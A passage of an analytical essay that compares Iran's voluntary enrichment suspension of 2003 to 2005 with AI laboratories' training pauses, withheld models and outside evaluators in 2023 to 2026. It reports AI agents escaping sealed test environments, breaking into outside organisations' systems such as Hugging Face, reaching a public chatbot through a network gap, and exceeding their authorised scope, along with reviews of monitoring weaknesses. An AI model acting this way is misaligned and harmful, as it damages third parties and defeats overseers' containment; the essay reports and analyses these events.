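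Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief negotiator, explained his government's thinking in a speech to a council of senior officials, published as *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier* (Rouhani, 2005). Iran expected the Board to send its case to the UN Security Council, which could impose sanctions. The United States had just invaded Iraq, and Tehran did not feel ready for that confrontation.

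### What Iran promised and what Europe offered

The British, French and German foreign ministers visited Tehran on 21 October 2003. UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence* reproduces their joint statement with Iran, in which Iran said it had decided "voluntarily" to suspend all enrichment and reprocessing "as defined by the IAEA". (Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel.) Iran also agreed to sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

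The ministers offered little that anyone could measure. They recognised Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and said Iran "could expect easier access to modern technology" once their concerns were resolved. According to Rouhani, the promise that mattered was to resist American pressure to send the case to the Security Council. He said the Europeans kept that promise at the Board's meeting that November.

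Rouhani also said that Iran's leaders had decided on these steps beforehand and would have announced them unilaterally if the talks had failed. If so, the Europeans paid for a freeze that they would have received anyway. He had a reason to say this, since some of his listeners thought he had conceded too much to foreigners. But the claim is plausible, and it shows how little may separate a unilateral freeze from a negotiated one. **A government that has already decided to stop can still try to get paid for stopping.**

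The Paris Agreement of 15 November 2004 was more precise. In the text, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives* (2004), the Europeans recognised the suspension as "a voluntary confidence building measure and not a legal obligation". Iran would sustain it "while negotiations proceed" on a long-term agreement. That agreement would give the Europeans "objective guarantees" that the programme was peaceful, and give Iran "firm guarantees" of nuclear, technological and economic cooperation and "firm commitments on security issues".

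Some of the European concessions would come sooner. Talks on a trade agreement with the European Union would resume once inspectors had verified the suspension, and the Europeans would support Iran's bid to open negotiations on joining the World Trade Organization.

The Europeans had demanded an indefinite suspension until the parties reached a long-term agreement, but Tehran had objected to the word "indefinite," according to Global Policy Forum. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Hossein Mousavian, who led the Iranian delegation in Paris, told state television that Tehran would decide how long the suspension lasted. The final wording of the clause on duration let both sides claim success, but it did not specify how to determine whether negotiations had stopped proceeding.

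### The dispute over what had to stop

In the Tehran statement, Iran left the definition of enrichment activities to the Agency, then spent a year disputing it. The statement set no starting date, and the Arms Control Association's *With Deadline Looming, European Foreign Ministers Strike Deal* notes that Iran had not stopped a week later. The suspension began on 10 November 2003.

Iran's first detailed list of suspended activities, in December 2003, covered running and installing centrifuges, but companies could still make parts under existing contracts. In February 2004 Iran extended the freeze to assembling centrifuges and, "to the furthest extent possible", to making parts. In March it told the Agency that three private companies would keep making parts anyway because of a contract dispute with Iran's atomic energy organisation.

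Iran and the Agency disagreed more sharply over uranium conversion. In April 2004 Iran said it would test the uranium hexafluoride production line at its Isfahan plant. The Agency replied that a test with so much uranium would amount to producing feed material for enrichment. Iran answered in May that it had never pledged not to produce feed material. According to the Agency's record, however, Iran's notice of 10 November 2003 had included that pledge. The December list had replaced it with a statement that feed material was not being produced.

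| Activity | Iran's list of December 2003 | Additions of February 2004 | Paris Agreement, November 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running centrifuges | Suspended | Unchanged | Suspended |
| Assembling centrifuges | Allowed, with storage open to inspectors | Suspended | Suspended |
| Making centrifuge parts | No new contracts | Suspended as far as possible | Suspended |
| Converting uranium to gas | Not covered, in Iran's view | Unchanged | Suspended |

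The wording mattered because a state that stops only the last stage of production can stockpile what it will need when it restarts. In June 2004, after the Board criticised these gaps, Iran gave six days' notice that it would resume making parts and assembling centrifuges. By October it had assembled 1,274 rotors, the spinning tubes inside centrifuges. That was enough for more than seven cascades the size of the idle one at its Natanz pilot plant, which had 164 centrifuges.

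The Paris text closed most of these gaps by listing the activities. It did not explicitly mention research, and within two weeks Iran asked to keep 20 sets of centrifuge components for research and development. Twenty centrifuges would enrich hardly any uranium, but Iran had never run a full cascade, and its engineers may have needed practice more than output. This nearly wrecked the agreement, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Says Iran Deal Is Not Reassuring*. Iran dropped the request after the Europeans agreed that the Board's resolution would describe the suspension as "non-legally binding". Iran also let the Agency place the 20 sets under surveillance, according to ElBaradei's (2004) *Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*.

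A government that wanted to freeze AI research would also have to decide how much preparatory work the freeze should cover. Iran's case suggests deciding this before the freeze begins, because Iran saw each later correction as a new demand, while the Europeans thought they were closing a loophole.

### What the inspectors could and could not see

The Agency could check a good deal at the sites Iran had declared. Its inspectors visited the pilot plant at Natanz every month, reviewed surveillance records from the cascade hall, and examined the seals on equipment and uranium for tampering. They also arranged to visit nine declared workshops that had made centrifuge parts. By the end of November 2004 they had verified the wider suspension agreed in Paris.

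Centrifuge parts were harder to monitor than uranium. After Iran resumed assembling centrifuges in June 2004, the Agency proposed to seal each finished rotor. Iran had not agreed by November, and the inspectors reported that they could not consider their monitoring of the assembly effective without seals.

The Agency was less certain about places that Iran had not declared. It had accounted for all the declared nuclear material but could not conclude that Iran had no undeclared material or activities. It expected to need longer than usual to decide because Iran had concealed so much before. At the Tehran company where Iran had tested centrifuges, for example, it had refused inspectors access in early 2003, moved the equipment elsewhere and renovated part of the workshop to hide the traces.

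A second site, Lavisan-Shian, had housed a physics centre linked to the defence ministry. By the time inspectors arrived in June 2004, Iran had demolished every building there. Iran attributed the demolition to a dispute with the city of Tehran and supplied documents. The inspectors found no nuclear material in the soil, but they noted that the demolition would have made any such material very hard to detect. They also had little legal authority to investigate weapons work that did not involve nuclear material.

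So in November 2004 the Europeans could be fairly sure that the centrifuges at Natanz were idle, but not that Natanz was Iran's only enrichment plant. A suspension at declared sites was still useful, since any secret plant would have had to operate without the equipment and uranium that the inspectors were watching.

### What Iran did with the time

In the translation in USIP's *Rouhani in his own words*, Rouhani told his critics that in the first suspension Iran had agreed to stop only the work that was free of technical problems. He said Iran was installing equipment at Isfahan during the talks, and the calm they created let it finish the work there. RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, quotes him as adding that in technology "we are in better shape than we were last year."

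Rouhani probably gave the speech in October or November 2004, although USIP dates it to mid-2005, during the Paris suspension. He ended by inviting his listeners to break their fast, which suggests Ramadan, and the last Ramadan before the text was published fell in those months. He also said that ten countries had joined the European Union since the previous year, which they did in May 2004. His remarks therefore describe the looser suspension of 2003 and 2004, which Iran had defined so that Isfahan could operate.

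He may have exaggerated to impress a sceptical audience, but the inspectors' records support his main point. Iran began testing the conversion lines in March 2004 and had made 40 to 45 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride by June. In August it started a larger run with 37 tonnes of yellowcake. By October it had made about two tonnes of uranium tetrafluoride, the last compound before hexafluoride in the conversion process.

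None of this proves that Iran was buying time to build a bomb, and Rouhani denied in the same speech that it had ever wanted one. He did say that Iran needed time to complete its fuel cycle, after which the world would have to accept it, as it had accepted Brazil's. The Europeans had hoped the suspension would show that Iran was willing to do without enrichment, but Rouhani, as Iran's chief negotiator, was telling his colleagues that the suspension would help Iran keep enrichment.

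### How each side explained the breakdowns

Each side accused the other of breaking the first bargain. Rouhani said the Europeans had promised to get Iran's case off the Board's agenda in June 2004 and failed, so Iran resumed making centrifuge parts. He blamed the failure on American opposition, but also on the start of work at Isfahan. In its September resolution, the Board regretted that the suspension had fallen "significantly short" of what the Agency understood Iran to have promised.

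The Paris suspension failed because Iran and the Europeans could not agree on what would replace it. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Agrees to Temporarily Suspend Uranium-Enrichment Program* had predicted that the "objective guarantees" would be contentious. The Europeans thought the only convincing guarantee was for Iran to have no enrichment plant. Iran thought close monitoring of a working plant should be enough, and in March 2005 it proposed restarting enrichment in stages. A compromise on monitoring could not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whether Iran would have a plant at all.

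On 1 August 2005 Iran told the Agency that it would restart conversion at Isfahan. It said the Europeans were prolonging the talks to extend the suspension and had no intention of accepting its right to enrich. Four days later the Europeans presented their full offer, which included a guaranteed supply of reactor fuel if Iran gave up making its own. Iran rejected the offer and resumed conversion on 8 August. The Europeans said Iran had broken the Paris Agreement while negotiations were under way.

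Both complaints had some basis. The Europeans had taken nearly nine months to make a full offer, and Iran announced its decision to restart without waiting a few more days to read the offer. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, who was far less interested in a compromise than his predecessor, became president that week. But Iran made the decision before he took office, so the change of government can't fully explain it.

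The Board passed resolutions in August and September 2005 and on 4 February 2006, as UN Security Council (2012) records. It used the February resolution to report Iran to the Security Council, a few weeks after Iran had resumed work on enrichment itself. In July 2006 the Council made suspension compulsory. Iran refused to comply, though it had earlier kept a voluntary freeze, imperfectly, for most of two years.

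### Who pays for the wait

A freeze that lasts as long as the talks do gives the restrained party more reason to hurry than the other side. The restrained party loses work every month, while the other side gets much of what it wants on the first day and has to make its own concessions only if the talks succeed. If the other side doubts that it will find the final terms acceptable, it is in its interest to keep talking.

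An invented example shows how far this can go. Suppose that a freeze costs the restrained party 1 a month and that a final agreement would be worth 20 to it. Let $h$ be the chance that the talks succeed in any given month. Another month of waiting is worthwhile while

$$20h > 1,$$

that is, while $h$ is above 5 per cent. The other side only has to keep the restrained party's hopes slightly above that level. But with a true chance of 5 per cent a month, the talks take 20 months on average, and the restrained party will on average have paid 20 by the time they succeed. Waiting will have consumed everything that the agreement was worth to it.

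A time limit would help, since a six-month freeze could cause no more than six months of delay. Rewards during the freeze would also help, and the Paris Agreement provided these to a small extent. In May 2005 the World Trade Organization agreed to open membership talks with Iran, but this was a minor reward for a government whose main demand was recognition of its right to enrich uranium.

The model assumes that the freeze is a sacrifice, but Rouhani's account implies that the first one was not. Iran also gained from delay in 2004, because it could finish the conversion plant at Isfahan while postponing referral to the Security Council. The Paris Agreement then extended the freeze to conversion and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. That left Iran with little useful work to do and more reason to resent slow talks, and when it restarted work, it began at Isfahan.

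The side requesting a freeze has to decide how broad it should be. A narrow freeze is easy to keep, but it is weak evidence of intentions and may leave the important work untouched. Broadening the freeze makes it better evidence but, for the same reason, harder to sustain while negotiators argue. The Europeans were right to insist on a broad freeze, but once they had it, they needed to make a full offer much sooner than they did.

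### The enrichment halt in the talks of 2025 and 2026

A temporary halt to enrichment returned to the negotiations after Iran had spent two decades building a far larger programme. A 2015 agreement, which later collapsed, had capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent without banning it. In May 2025 unnamed Iranian officials told reporters that Iran might stop enriching for a year in exchange for the release of frozen funds and recognition of its right to enrich. Iran's foreign ministry denied this. The next month Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites.

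Longer halts came up in 2026, during a second war that began on 28 February. On 9 June the Russian news site Lenta.ru relayed a New York Times report that the United States and Iran were discussing a ban of about 15 years. Latin Times' *U.S. and Iran Reportedly Weigh Memorandum That Would Freeze Enrichment* (2026) described a framework with a halt of 15 to 20 years, the dismantling of Iran's nuclear facilities, and inspections.

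The interim agreement that followed in June postponed the question of enrichment. AFP's *Iran Media Says US Draft Deal Includes 60-Day Nuclear Talks* (2026) reported that the draft set aside 60 days for nuclear negotiations. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), Iran would at least have to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions but not end them permanently. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, later complained that fighting had resumed after 15 days.

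By November mediators were proposing a cap on enrichment instead of a halt. Sputnik's *US, Iran Nearing Preliminary Nuclear Deal* (2026), relaying the Saudi-owned channel Al Arabiya, described a plan by Qatar and Pakistan to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent. Later that month, however, Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared* reported that the talks had stalled and that Washington wanted a written guarantee that Iran would eliminate its stockpile and not resume enrichment. Araghchi was willing to discuss the stockpile but not to send it abroad.

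The inspectors can see much less than they could in 2004. The Agency withdrew them at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement signed in Cairo that September set out procedures for their return, but Iran declared it void on 20 November, according to an Agency report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. In September 2026 inspectors visited the Bushehr power station, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they have had no access to any other facility. The Board referred Iran to the Security Council the same month.

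Before the bombing of June 2025, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Nobody outside Iran has verified where it is now. Reuters reports that inspectors have also never entered an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025 (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November, the United States and the three European governments accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

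The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, so a halt would at first reduce its output very little and would be weak evidence of its intentions. Iran would also keep its existing stockpile. Shipping that uranium abroad would be harder to undo than diluting it, which may be why the United States keeps raising the idea and Iran keeps refusing.

The problem of unequal waiting has also returned. "We have time, frankly," President Trump said of the war in late October, according to Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days*. Iran is keeping the Strait of Hormuz, a major shipping route, closed until Washington meets its conditions, which makes delay harder on others. The draft framework reported that month would divide the bargain into phases and have an independent body verify each one before the next began. Neither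 side would then have to wait long for its reward, but the plan could work only if Iran first let the inspectors back in.

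## AI companies that paused training or withheld models

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The signatories wanted a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included all the main developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

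No leading laboratory paused training after an open letter in March 2023 called for a six-month pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. But he also criticised the letter for lacking technical nuance, and a company between large training runs gives up nothing by saying that it is not training a model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July.

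The open letter "Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not explain how anyone could tell, before training a model, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. It also called for the laboratories to stop together, which gave none of them a reason to stop first.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to match its safeguards to what its models could do, and to pause the training of more powerful models if the safeguards fell behind. The promise did not depend on what competitors did. It required no immediate sacrifice, but it gave employees, customers and critics something specific to hold the company to.

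Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Anthropic argued that a careful company that stops alone lets less careful ones set the pace, and loses the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. If the danger comes from the most capable model anywhere, one company's pause does little to reduce it. Arguably, a company that expects to break a promise under pressure should also amend it beforehand rather than let others rely on it.

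If every developer promised to stop only when it had a significant lead, none would stop in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to skimp on safeguards. Developers also use models internally that are more capable than the ones they sell, so Anthropic can only estimate its lead, and outsiders, including its competitors, can't tell whether its promise currently binds it. Russia's missile moratorium had a similar defect, since Russia itself decided when the moratorium's condition had lapsed.

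The revision also showed that such a policy binds a company only loosely, since Anthropic rewrote its own rule and faced some bad publicity as a result. Both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work within six months of the change, so the newsletter Transformer was premature in headlining its article about it *The end of voluntary pauses*.

### OpenAI's two weeks in the summer

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure and shut down a computing service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

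OpenAI's second worry was about an upcoming model, Astra. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded that Astra might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. It published that conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The company took longer to disclose that it had stopped work. On 18 August, in a post titled *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (RL) on its latest models intended for release. RL follows pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. During RL, the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.

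The two-week figure covers only part of what OpenAI stopped. Immediately after the incident, it also stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It resumed some of that work fairly quickly and waited for better isolation before resuming the rest. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, as OpenAI disclosed four days later in *Path to Astra* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and tests continued.

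OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It also estimated that its expanded monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. These burdens would make the pause a fairly costly signal if rivals could confirm them, but rivals had only OpenAI's word.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for part of this time, between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers were testing the company's monitoring system, not checking whether training had stopped.

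OpenAI did not say when the two weeks began. If they began on 20 July, they ended by 3 August, more than two weeks before the company told anyone.

OpenAI had interrupted work on at least one other model before then. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company gave some employees access to a model trained for long tasks, saw failures that its usual tests had missed, and paused that access. Outsiders can't detect a pause like this because it happens inside the company and involves a model that no customer has seen.

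### What Anthropic stopped

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar incidents and stopped all such tests. It reported this on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Among 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told Claude that it was not.

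The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins. If a victim can miss an intrusion into its own computers, a competitor has little chance of noticing that another company has stopped a training run.

Anthropic gave a fuller account on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), after the UK's AI Security Institute had reported an incident from its own tests of Claude. Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused "higher-risk" RL environments on unreleased models for several weeks. An RL environment is a practice task and the rules for scoring it. Most RL had resumed, but some environments were still awaiting manual review or a better monitoring tool.

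Press reports made the pause sound larger than it was. Nolan (2026), writing for Fortune, described Anthropic as having paused training of unreleased models, when it had paused only the riskier exercises within that training. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had not specified when it would lift its halt on external cyber tests, but according to Anthropic's site, the tests had resumed under new rules. Either some readers missed that statement or Anthropic added it later.

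The August post also described an April freeze, in which Anthropic stopped all changes to its RL environments for about a month because staff were producing new ones faster than reviewers could vet them. Anthropic flagged more than a tenth of the environments and reinstated them only after repairs. The freeze involved less restraint than its name suggests, because the company could have kept training on the environments it already had.

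### OpenAI's wider halt in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later halted all other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as any other use of them with tools, according to the company report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. This halt was much broader than the one in the summer. OpenAI would end it only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system to look for others.

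OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) linked the halt to those incidents, while OpenAI's own report attributed it to the breach of 20 September. The company also said it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

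OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count starts on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped a single run. The wider halt began later and may have lasted only six days.

OpenAI also judged for itself when its conditions had been met. It set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, repaired the weaknesses they found and resumed training. It announced the restart on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before, METR and Redwood had published a summary of their summer review, which found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI said it had since repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified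 the repairs.

### How late outsiders heard

Several of the dates are missing, so some of the lags below are upper limits.

| Step | When it took effect | When the company disclosed it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic stops changing RL environments | April | 31 August | At least four months |
| OpenAI pauses RL for two weeks | No date given; probably 20 July or later | 18 August | Up to 29 days |
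| Anthropic stops all cyber tests | 23 July | 30 July; fuller account on 31 August | 7 days; 39 for the fuller account |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments | No date given; probably 23 July or later | 31 August | Up to 39 days |
| OpenAI restarts its largest RL run | 28 August | 1 September | 4 days |
| OpenAI stops one run, then widens the halt | 20 September, then by 25 September | 25 September | Up to 5 days |
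| OpenAI resumes training | 1 October | 23 October | 22 days |

Companies have decent reasons to delay an announcement. An early one can point attackers to an unrepaired weakness, and Anthropic needed a few days to find and warn the organisations that Claude had broken into. A month's delay is harder to explain this way, since a company can announce that it has stopped training without describing the flaw.

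The last lag in the table matters most for restraint between rivals. OpenAI trained for 22 days before telling the public that its halt was over, twice as long as the halt had lasted by OpenAI's count. **A competitor that had paused training in response would have stayed paused for three weeks while OpenAI trained.** When Eisenhower declared in 1959 that the United States was free to resume nuclear tests, he promised to give notice before resuming them. OpenAI gave conditions for resuming but did not promise advance notice.

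Pauses this short also leave little time to detect cheating. In the hypothetical example of the false pledge, a small yearly chance of discovery added up over five years, but over 11 days the chance would be close to zero.

### Models kept back from the public

A company can also finish a model and decline to sell it. This is much easier to check than a pause in training, because customers know whether they can use the model. Their lack of access doesn't show whether the company is using the model itself.

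In April 2026 Anthropic said it would not release its Claude Mythos model publicly, because of cybersecurity concerns. It gave an early version, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations. By 7 May, about a month later, OpenAI was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview to people who defend critical infrastructure, according to a digest of the company's announcements by the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026). OpenAI gave ordinary users the standard safeguards, verified defenders looser ones, and authorised testers the most permissive model. The two companies' products served a similar purpose but may not have been equally capable.

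OpenAI offered something similar within weeks, but it restricted access too. Anthropic deserves little credit for this, since OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Both companies kept such restrictions for months. In August Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5 with safeguards, while selected partners used Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards. In September OpenAI prepared to sell Astra widely but limited its advanced cyber capabilities at first to a small group of testers. This kind of restraint costs companies fairly little revenue, because they withhold one dangerous ability and sell the rest.

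On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Vetting customers would not address this risk, because it came from the model's own behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-6.1 Astra with rival models, so outsiders cannot tell whether rivals have caught up.

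Withholding a model from customers may not slow its developer down. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this trend was clear only because METR included models Anthropic had not released. A developer could therefore withhold its best model from the public, get credit for restraint and still use the model to build a better one.

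### Repairing safeguards or persuading rivals

The pauses of the summer and September were meant to repair safeguards. Each company stopped because something had gone wrong in its own systems, and resumed when it judged the problem fixed. Neither made resuming conditional on what the other did. Rivals also could not have joined several of the pauses in response, because the companies disclosed them only when they were largely over.

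In its August post, Anthropic distinguished between pacing within a company and pacing across the field. The first means choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. The second means preventing a race in which everyone cuts corners, which the post said requires coordination that is "legible and verifiable". Anthropic put its own pauses in the first category.

A pause for repairs can even be unwelcome to a competitor, because the company that paused returns with better security and the same ambitions, and may then train faster than before. The pause does show that the company's managers will stop when they find a serious fault, which is useful to know before making an agreement with them, but it doesn't show that they would stop when nothing has gone wrong and a rival is close behind.

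Disclosure did more than the pauses to change a rival's behaviour. Anthropic searched its test records because OpenAI had published what its agents did to Hugging Face, and it stopped its cyber tests within two days of that disclosure. OpenAI had not asked it to. Anthropic was reacting to evidence of a danger it might share. This mechanism differs from the reciprocation Osgood had in mind and apparently works faster.

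Anthropic's next pause was closer to a signal, since no incident had prompted it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if Amodei was not satisfied with progress on safety. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

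Anthropic added a 14-day waiting period before it would use any new frontier model to help build the next one. This addresses the weakness in only withholding a model from customers, which is that the company can still use it to build its successor. But the wait is well short of the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

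The delay also did not cover smaller-scale research. In the notes to his essay, Amodei acknowledged that this research was continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Iran's engineers also kept working on what their first suspension did not cover, although Amodei, unlike Iran's negotiators, disclosed the continuing work voluntarily.

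The November announcement was more believable than the earlier ones for two reasons. Anthropic had sold shares to the public on 19 November, and a listed company that lies to investors about its next product risks being sued. By then it also had outside evaluators working in its offices.

Amodei asked Congress to regulate all the companies, arguing that voluntary steps by single companies were not enough. He did not ask his competitors to delay their own pretraining in return. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Their proposal concerned future systems and would not have required OpenAI to pause any training in December.

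### Calls for a slower pace

Amodei's appeal grew out of a campaign that had begun in the summer. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter called for greater coordination on the pace of development. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had signed such a letter, and that it wanted the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. Lawfulness matters because competition law can treat an agreement between rivals to slow product development as collusion.

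The 2023 letter came largely from people outside the leading laboratories and demanded a halt with a fixed standard and duration. In 2026, people who ran one of those laboratories asked for a slower pace without specifying how slow.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. The same day, Altman agreed that development needed pacing and pledged to match the commitment on evaluators. Musk posted that "Dario is right".

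This is the clearest case of reciprocation among AI companies so far, and it followed Osgood's pattern of a specific, announced step that a rival could copy. The step concerned openness, and neither company promised to train more slowly. Openness may have been the right place to start, because an embedded evaluator with enough access could see whether a pause was real. The 2026 pauses had suffered because nobody could check this.

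### Whether the evaluators have arrived

Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. The choice was odd because the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic would also pay Accenture directly for the work.

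Later in October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers access comparable to that of its own risk staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes the terms. METR is so far the only evaluator with this level of access.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the terms. OpenAI had tried a narrower arrangement with METR and Redwood in the summer, which CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes.

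| | OpenAI's pilot, July to August | METR at Anthropic, from October | OpenAI's agreements of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, for three weeks | Six researchers | Varies; Apollo sends six people for four months, Transluce works for six weeks |
| Access | Code, documents and some technical staff, with an escort on site | Company laptops, office space and internal tools; staff encouraged to talk | Agreed separately for each assessment; no access to the company's internal chat |
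| Publication | A broad summary; OpenAI could redact it, and the reviewers could not disclose the redactions | METR publishes its own findings; Anthropic may remove only narrow categories, and METR may object publicly | Varies; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic has largely kept its promise, at least with METR. The arrangement has already produced an unwelcome finding. METR's report on the speed of Anthropic's research led Ajeya Cotra of METR to think the company had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow that acceleration, along with some of the findings that had most influenced METR's view of the risk. Readers know about the redactions but can't judge how much they matter.

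OpenAI has only partly kept Altman's pledge to match employee-level access, since the November agreements provide short projects with a scope fixed in advance. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September, which sets a weaker standard than Altman's pledge. Nathan Calvin, quoted by thezvi, called METR's part extremely narrow but the collaborations a reasonable first step. They may well grow, as OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment with broader access in early 2027.

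As thezvi notes, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. If OpenAI announced another halt, the evaluators it has let in would have no mandate to confirm it. METR's team at Anthropic, by contrast, can examine Anthropic's practices and publish what it finds.

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Frightened employees are less likely to tell an outside evaluator that a supposedly paused training run is still going.

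### The refusals

President Trump rejected a slowdown after OpenAI's September halt. Days after agreeing with China's leader to share information on AI dangers, he told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was far ahead of China. The following week he praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing". The White House accord commits its signatories, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, to independent evaluation, but it is voluntary and sets no limit on training.

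Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary because companies already stop when they need to, without coordination. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that he cited Meta's delay of a model as evidence. The pauses of 2026 partly support him, since OpenAI and Anthropic stopped without an order from anyone, but they did so mostly after their models had broken into other people's computers.

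In his November essay, Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first and companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This is close to the promise Anthropic withdrew in February, but it lacks the written policy that defined when the earlier promise applied.

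## Government pledges on the military use of AI and the US-China talks

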